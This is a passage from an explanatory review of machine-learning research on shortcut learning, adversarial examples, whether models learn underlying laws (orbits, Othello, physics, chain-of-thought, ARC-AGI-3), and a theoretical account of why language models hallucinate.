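Once the network has memorised the exceptions and gives every right answer a probability of 0.99, the total is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. If the shape is equally visible in every picture, the signal for learning it is then a fiftieth of its original strength.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its experiment, light intensity indicated whether a modified picture showed a cat or a dog. The network failed to learn other features that were still in the pictures, such as whiskers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When a slight shift of the points made horizontal position alone enough to separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position. Without the shift, it used both.

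*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) examines a case where the true rule is harder to learn than the shortcut. The right answer depends on "one or the other but not both" of two inputs, while the spurious feature is a simple linear cue. The spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. According to the main theorem, the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible. A preference for simple rules usually helps networks on new cases, but here it leads them to rely on the wrong cue. The theorem applies to a small two-layer network, so engineers cannot use it to determine how strong a correlation a large one can tolerate.

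Engineers usually can't fix a shortcut by repairing one layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that the whole network contributed to the shortcut. Shallow layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while deep layers mostly lost the true one.

Penalties on large weights are not a reliable remedy either. Suppose a true cue and a spurious cue always agree in the training data, and the right prediction is twice the true cue. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for every non-negative pair, so the model may put all the weight on the spurious cue. A penalty on their squares favours weights of 1 and 1. If the spurious cue later reverses, the two cues cancel and the prediction is always zero. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work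 As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) proves that penalties on absolute sizes can increase a linear model's reliance on a shortcut. Squared penalties reduce it, but they can weaken true cues that nobody has identified in advance. When two cues always agree, the training data cannot show which is spurious, so any remedy needs an extra assumption or other data.

### Classifying with a generator

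Generative classifiers rely on the assumption that the true cue goes with the label more consistently than the spurious one. They also avoid some of the starvation, because a generator has to predict the whole picture, including the bird, while an ordinary classifier can reach a low loss with the background alone. To classify images, Li and colleagues compared how well a diffusion model predicted added noise under each label. They averaged the errors over 100 random draws of noise for each bird picture, so choosing between two labels took 200 runs of the network.

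For text, they compared how probable a passage was after each label's token. Suppose the three tokens of a comment have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 after "toxic", and 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02 after "not toxic". Multiplying each set gives 0.001 and 0.0002. If both labels are equally common, the probability that the comment is toxic is 5/6, or about 83%.

The benchmarks contain several kinds of spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few blond people are men, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. Camelyon17 is the collection of tissue slides that uses three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and periods, and CivilComments contains online comments in which mentions of some demographic groups are correlated with toxicity. In the table,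 the harder test is accuracy at the unseen hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, in-distribution | Generative classifier, in-distribution | Ordinary classifier, harder test | Generative classifier, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
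| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on every harder test, and on CelebA and CivilComments they showed effective robustness. Their advantage over methods designed to counter shortcuts varied by dataset. Those methods reached at most 32.9% on Waterbirds, but one reached 68.9% on CelebA, half a point below the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's in-distribution accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier, so its error rate was more than twice as high. A website that mostly receives comments like those in the training data might reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier.

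Measurements during training on CivilComments support the starvation explanation. The ordinary classifier's gradients on comments that fitted the shortcut quickly vanished, while the generative classifier's grew slightly. Li and colleagues also tested whether learning to predict text was enough to improve accuracy. They moved the label token to the end of each comment, so the model still learned to predict the text but estimated the label from it, as an ordinary classifier does. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without text prediction and 61.4% with the label at the start. The gain therefore came from predicting the text given the label.

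A simple case shows when the method should work. Suppose a true cue averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a spurious cue of +1 or −1 matches the label 90% of the time. The basic generative classifier in Li and colleagues' analysis weights each independent cue by the difference between its two averages, divided by its variance within a label:

true cue: 2 / 0.15² ≈ 89, spurious cue: 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4

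The true cue gets 20 times the weight. If its standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6 and this advantage almost disappears. In Li and colleagues' simulations with this noisier cue, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one both in-distribution and under shift.

Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers in the table from scratch, and the largest had 395 million parameters. This made the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold against the large pretrained models that developers now normally start from. In a preliminary test on CelebA, pretraining improved an ordinary classifier but didn't close much of the gap. The image generators also used a pretrained network to compress the pictures. With a simple compression method fitted only to each benchmark's own pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 61.7%, still almost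 twice the ordinary classifier's, and accuracy at the unseen hospital rose to 93.8%. Li and colleagues also call the computation needed for each classification impractically high.

### SpuriVerse

Pretraining on broad data does not remove shortcuts. Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse to look for them in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Such a model may answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the picture shows sunshine. The researchers started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. The team generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept an error pattern only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points. This left 124 patterns, each with one original picture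 and ten generated ones that contain the cue.

On the original pictures, 15 models scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, they scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. The way the pictures were chosen exaggerates this gap, because every original picture came from a question that GPT-4o had failed, and other models may fail the same questions. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. The best model on them, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on the random questions.

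Warning models about misleading cues in the prompt helped, raising GPT-4o's score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the patterns and tested them on original pictures from the others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen patterns | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen patterns | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions |
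|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that they had previously relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. But the cue points to a wrong answer in all the generated pictures, so the models may have learned only to avoid the most obvious answer. This would also raise scores on unseen patterns and lower them on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The test set is also small. It contains one fifth of the 124 patterns, or about 25, so each original picture is worth about four percentage points.

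### Which cues do text classifiers use?

A model does not necessarily use every cue that predicts the label in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* by training two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed surface patterns, and the researchers kept ten that statistical tests linked to a particular answer. For instance, shared words were linked to "follows" and negation to "contradicts". A second language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. If the probability of the linked answer fell clearly, the classifier had been using the pattern.

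BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high in the data when it was present. An audit of training data can therefore suggest which shortcuts to look for, but confirming that a model uses them requires testing the model.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain the classifiers. On a test where shared words are misleading, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, and it lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points.

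On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced examples raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Both final accuracies are well above those of Li and colleagues' generative classifier, although the two teams may have defined the groups differently. BERT's pretraining probably explains part of the gap. Retraining the last layer did not work for the sentence pairs, so where to intervene seems to depend on the task.

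The same search found surface patterns in data on which chatbot answers people prefer. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals were the strongest cue to which answer was preferred, and length and formatting were important cues elsewhere. A reward model that learned to recognise preferred answers by these cues could, during post-training, lead a chatbot to generate answers with the same features. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model, so this is only a possibility.

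### Many tiny changes

Attackers can also exploit a system's cues deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a system fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a picture has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight is +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. The score then moves by

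10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

Changing the score from −5 to +5 raises a standard two-label classifier's probability for the wrong answer from 0.7% to 99.3%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.1. A classifier can therefore classify images from a noisy camera correctly and still fail on a picture that looks clean.

To attack a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the slope of the loss with respect to each input instead of each parameter:

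altered input = input + ε × sign of the slope

Here ε is the size of the change. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits.

The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly between a picture and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were unusually nonlinear in the directions that attacks use.

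### Are fragile patterns real features?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that attacks work because classifiers use patterns that are predictive but fragile. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature with an average of zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each input. Ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust.

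In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture until a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored it under that label, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Almost nothing except the alterations connected the training pictures to their labels, so the alterations for "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. In a companion experiment, they built pictures that kept mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier with considerable robustness.

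A fragile feature need not be a shortcut. The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut that misleads a classifier as soon as the mix of pictures changes, but a fragile pattern could hold in every natural picture and fail only under attack. This difference may explain why, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, resistance to attacks does not carry over to distribution shift.

Critics dispute how much the experiment explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the fragile patterns are useful mainly to models trained on labels, like those in the experiment. The patterns lose most of their value when models are trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. Even the supposedly robust features gave these other models hardly any robustness. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile patterns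 are entangled with features people recognise and so are less mysterious than they look.

Some attacks may not use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed examples that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The 2019 experiment is strong evidence that classifiers can learn predictive, fragile patterns, but it does not show that every attack depends on them.

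### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even if the second has a different design and different training data. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture on their own computer and use it against a system whose parameters are secret. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. If adversarial examples instead exploited bugs in one model's parameters, they should transfer less well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that attacks hardly transferred between models trained by different methods, so similar data alone may not be enough for an attack to transfer.

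Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart. At that spacing, a step of length 1 along one direction changes the network's reading of each of the others by −0.5. An attacker may therefore be able to change one concept by pushing on others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create vulnerability. It also reports that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain why attacks transfer between models.

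There is less evidence from realistic networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that superposition and robustness affected each other in toy models. It could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, because it had no way to control superposition there. Interference comes from how a network stores information and fragile features come from the data, so both could contribute to adversarial examples.

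### Robustness in 2026

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step, the computer alters the training pictures to raise the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared models trained this way with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any colour value, as a share of its full range.

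| Test and limit | Robust models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. If only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The best models do better than these averages. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.3% under attack. The comparison is from 2026, but the models date from 2018 to 2024, so it may miss recent progress. The scores also cover only changes within the stated limit, which an attacker can exceed by putting a large sticker on a sign.

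Adversarially robust classifiers still use different cues from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four of them, the best of which scored 79.7% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under attack. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

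The average of about 50% follows from the design, because when two classifiers choose opposite labels, every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The result still shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence of a mismatch comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

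Language models have the same general weakness, and inputs designed to mislead them still cause failures.

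## Do they learn the process behind the data?

A system can avoid misleading cues and predict accurately without learning the process that produced its data. It may instead have learned many local rules that together cover the usual cases. Kepler's ellipses, for example, predicted where the planets would be, but nobody could use them to calculate the forces on the planets. Newton's laws give the same ellipses and also apply to other problems. Since both predict orbits well, we need a new task to distinguish them.

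### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test. The tester first proposes a world model, which is a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to each input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Lists with the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board.

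The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled lists of moves. They collected its predictions for other lists and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. Because the labels are random, an unseen board has no right answer. But if the network extrapolates based on the board, two lists that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

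The probe scores each of these properties from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). Both scores are necessary because a network that outputs 1 for every input does perfectly on the first property but fails on the second. Together, the scores describe the network's inductive bias, which every useful learning method must have, according to the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Orbits without Newton's law

For planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The 109-million-parameter model predicted new orbits very well. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

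The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out which law the network's predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), does not depend on distance at all. As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true states, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

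No network could work out a planet's mass, or the force on it, from the positions alone, because in these simulations the mass has almost no effect on the orbit, just as heavy and light objects fall equally fast in a vacuum. The task was still possible, because the fine-tuning data included two known forces from every test system, and anyone who knows Newton's law can calculate the rest from those. For example, if the force is 8 at one distance, it is 2 at twice the distance. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses, and again got a wrong law.

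The experiment supports the conclusion that the network did not use Newton's law to extrapolate. The five formulas are weaker evidence for the broader claim that it had learned five different laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula and may return a different one for each sample if the predictions are poor.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor, although their training text surely contained Newton's law. A model can evidently have learned a law and still not apply it to unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

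### Do Othello models represent the board?

Earlier researchers found evidence that networks trained only on lists of Othello moves represent the board. They trained a separate, simple predictor to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. Vafa and colleagues object that many different descriptions of a game may be readable this way, and that reading one does not show that the network uses it. Their own results are mixed. The table compares a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves with an otherwise identical one that had not.

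| Test after fine-tuning | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction (probe) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different predictions (probe) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black pieces | 85.5% | 96.5% |

Pretraining did not improve either probe score, although the pretrained transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. Pretraining did greatly improve accuracy on two natural questions about the board. The probe may be too demanding in one respect, because its random labels require a network to treat similar boards as unrelated, while most real questions depend on simple properties such as the number of pieces.

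The researchers suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, since that is all they need to predict moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This would reconcile the two sets of findings, since much of the board is readable from the network, but the network represents most reliably the parts that its training task required.

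### Physics in simulations and video

A plausible-looking video is weak evidence that its generator has learned the physics behind it. A ball dropped from rest falls about 1.2 metres in half a second and 4.9 metres in a second. A generator could instead show it falling at a constant 4.9 metres per second. The ball would start and end in the right places, but after half a second it would have fallen twice as far as it should. A test of physics therefore has to measure the motion, which is easier in simulations where the exact answer is known.

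In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested networks that forecast simulated physical processes. Each network received five frames and predicted the next ten. The researchers compared four versions of each of five designs on eight kinds of process, including waves and reacting chemicals. They measured the error relative to the size of the true values.

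The test conditions formed a grid of 25 cells, and the training data covered three of them. The starting pattern varied from simple to complex along one side of the grid, and the time between frames varied along the other while the equation stayed the same. Unfamiliar time steps increased the error far more than unfamiliar starting patterns did, and in the hardest cells the error was seven to eight times as high as under familiar conditions.

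A program that solves the equation could handle a longer interval by taking more small steps. The networks seem instead to have learned what usually changes between two frames at the spacing used in training. Another possible reason is that a network does a fixed amount of calculation per frame, which may be too little for a longer interval even if it has learned something close to the equation.

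Training on more varied and complex conditions only partly helped. It lowered the error on familiar cases, but the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error grew. This ratio can rise even when both errors fall. For example, if the familiar error drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and the unfamiliar one from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratio rises from 5 to 8. In 15 of 40 combinations of design and process, a pretrained network did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch. These results are only indirect evidence about commercial video generators, which are different networks.

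### Reasoning outside the training distribution

Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a language model generates before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that it mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. To control that data, they trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on letter puzzles.

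The puzzles combined two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. In one experiment, the training examples applied the first operation twice or combined the two in either order, and the test examples applied the second operation twice. Although both operations appeared in training, the models produced a fully correct solution only 0.01% of the time, compared with 100% on the combinations used in training.

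The written steps also did not always match the final answers. In that experiment, the steps were right but the answers were wrong. When the test reversed the order of the two operations used in training, the steps were wrong but the answers were right, which is possible because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. So neither correct steps nor a correct answer guarantees that the other is correct.

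Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained a very different result with similar puzzles in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on chains built from five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. After training on chains of three and five steps, the model solved 90.4% of nine-step chains when it wrote out its steps and 5.7% when it did not.

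They attribute this to a model's ability to reuse what it has learned about single steps. They prove that the error on the whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps, and that this constant does not grow with the number of steps.

The reuse was not perfect, however. A model trained only on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step chains. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would have solved about 77% of nine-step chains, but it solved 22.3%. The longer list of pending operations was also unfamiliar to the model. In a related experiment, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the model did not write down the remaining operations at each step.

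Pretraining alone does not explain why the two studies disagree, because Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they fine-tuned pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data in Zhao and colleagues' study contained only three combinations of two operations, which a model can learn as three separate routines. Liang and colleagues used five operations in many combinations, and their format recorded what remained to be done. Both differences make it more useful to learn the individual operations, but neither study compared the effects of the two. Models using chain-of-thought can clearly go beyond their training examples under some conditions, so "mirage" is too strong as a general verdict.

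### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, evaluates much larger systems on games that the systems' developers have not seen. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the system can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 110 are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

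The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a person playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / system's actions)²

Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5 out of 15. Suppose a system completes three of the five, matching the human on the first and taking twice as many actions on the other two. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

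(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

A low score can therefore hide some progress. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all.

| Time in 2026 | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
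| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the same model. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model loses anything it worked out but did not write in those notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

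Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning at each move. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression, against 7.8% officially. The first score is nearly five times the second, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold increase, so the two scores may not come from the same games.

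François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every customer but not software built for the test. By this standard, the 99.9% is a legitimate result for the model with its memory. The 62.7% is still better for comparing the model with other models' standard scores. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the newest result, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter by December.

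Stored answers can't easily explain these scores, because the test games are private. Practice on similar games more plausibly explains part of the rise, since developers of the later models knew the format and could have generated many such games for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes another private collection of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. When one of those games combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but they come from one collection and don't show what Anthropic trained on.

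### What reinforcement learning, search and tools add

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it can reward a method that no example in a fixed dataset contained. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the progress of reasoning models to combining generated reasoning with exact feedback, and argues that this works only where the model also knows enough about the field. The paper's evidence, mainly low scores on earlier puzzles, does not fully support its claim that models without such reasoning can only retrieve and blend training patterns.

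Learning can also continue during the test. In test-time training, the computer adjusts the network's parameters using the few examples that come with a puzzle before the network answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that this method can outperform pretrained models on the foundation's older, static puzzles. In a game, a system can also choose which observation to make next, for instance by pressing a key to see what moves.

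Tools let a system write its guess about the rules as a program and check it against what happens. According to ARC Prize, the winner of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize was a small open model that played by writing and running Python. If the program is accurate, the system can also use it to plan. With five keys there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten moves, far too many to try in the game, but software can test them all in the program without a penalty because the score counts only actions in the game. Such a program is an explicit world model, even if the network that wrote it contains none.

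Software tailored to known games is less informative. In the foundation's tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's builders had supplied much of the strategy that the model lacked.

### From small models to large ones

The orbit experiment shows that very accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law. One counterexample is enough to refute that guarantee for networks of any size. Larger networks might still learn such laws in some cases, or fail at a different rate. Training data and design also matter. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

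The letter puzzle results apply less directly. They show that models can fail on new combinations of familiar steps, which gives developers a reason to test larger systems for the same failure. But neither study used reinforcement learning, search or tools, and Liang and colleagues explicitly exclude reinforcement learning and search from their theory. The ARC-AGI-3 scores count against the claim that today's leading systems break down whenever a task is unfamiliar, but they do not show whether a system succeeded by learning a game's rules or by combining many strategies from similar games. The inductive bias probe could help distinguish these explanations, but it requires fitting a model to many new datasets. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the commercial models they tested, and running the full probe through prompts would have been too expensive.

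## Why do generators state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes produce a hallucination, a statement that is plausible but false. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining makes such errors likely and that the usual tests then reward them. Their main theorem relates a generator's error rate to how well it would separate valid statements from false ones.

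### A generator as a validity classifier

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors. They assume that the training text contains only valid ones, so the model can't have copied its errors from there. They then define a task in which a classifier must label statements as valid or not. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random.

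A language model can do this task because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/E. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or 0.27%. The theorem is

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid outputs. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same outputs. With a classification error of 10% and one valid date against 364 wrong ones, the bound is

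2 × 10% − 0.27% − δ = 19.7% − δ

If δ is one percentage point, at least 18.7% of the dates the model generates are wrong.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test statements, so each of the E errors has a weight of 1/(2E). If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its weight in the test.

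The classifier can also reject valid statements. If the rejected ones have a total probability of P in the training distribution, they add P/2 to the classification error. Because the training distribution contains no errors, P is also the total probability it gives to all statements below the threshold. The model's total for those same statements differs from P by at most δ. Each valid statement among them has a model probability of at most 1/E, so together they make up at most V/E of the model's total. The rest, at least P − δ − V/E, goes to false statements.

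The bound is almost exact for a model that has no information about a birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one, and its classification error is 50%. Since no output is above the threshold, δ is zero and the bound is 99.73%. The model's true error, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

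A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because its δ is large. Suppose 90% of the answers in the training text give the date and 10% are "I don't know". The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 90%. The classifier rejects the true date, which makes the classification error 45%. There are now two valid answers, so the bound is 90% − 0.5% − 90%, which is below zero and doesn't require the model to make any errors. A model that only repeats its training documents can also have a δ this large, because it gives no probability to valid statements outside those documents.

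Neither of these models predicts text well, and pretraining works against both. If the outputs above the threshold had too much total probability, scaling them down would lower the cross-entropy loss. Training therefore pushes δ towards zero in any network flexible enough to make that adjustment. This argument applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. In measurements OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

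### Facts that follow no pattern

Using the bound requires knowing the classification error. For facts that no rule predicts, such as birthdays, a method due to Alan Turing can estimate it. The share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday is not in the data.

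When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated base model still gives a date about as often as similar text would, and almost all of these dates are wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not be about the people whose birthdays appear once, because the model can memorise those dates. Language models rarely get country capitals wrong, and these appear many times in any large collection of text.

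For N training examples, the result that Kalai and colleagues prove holds with a probability of at least 99%:

generation error ≥ share appearing once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

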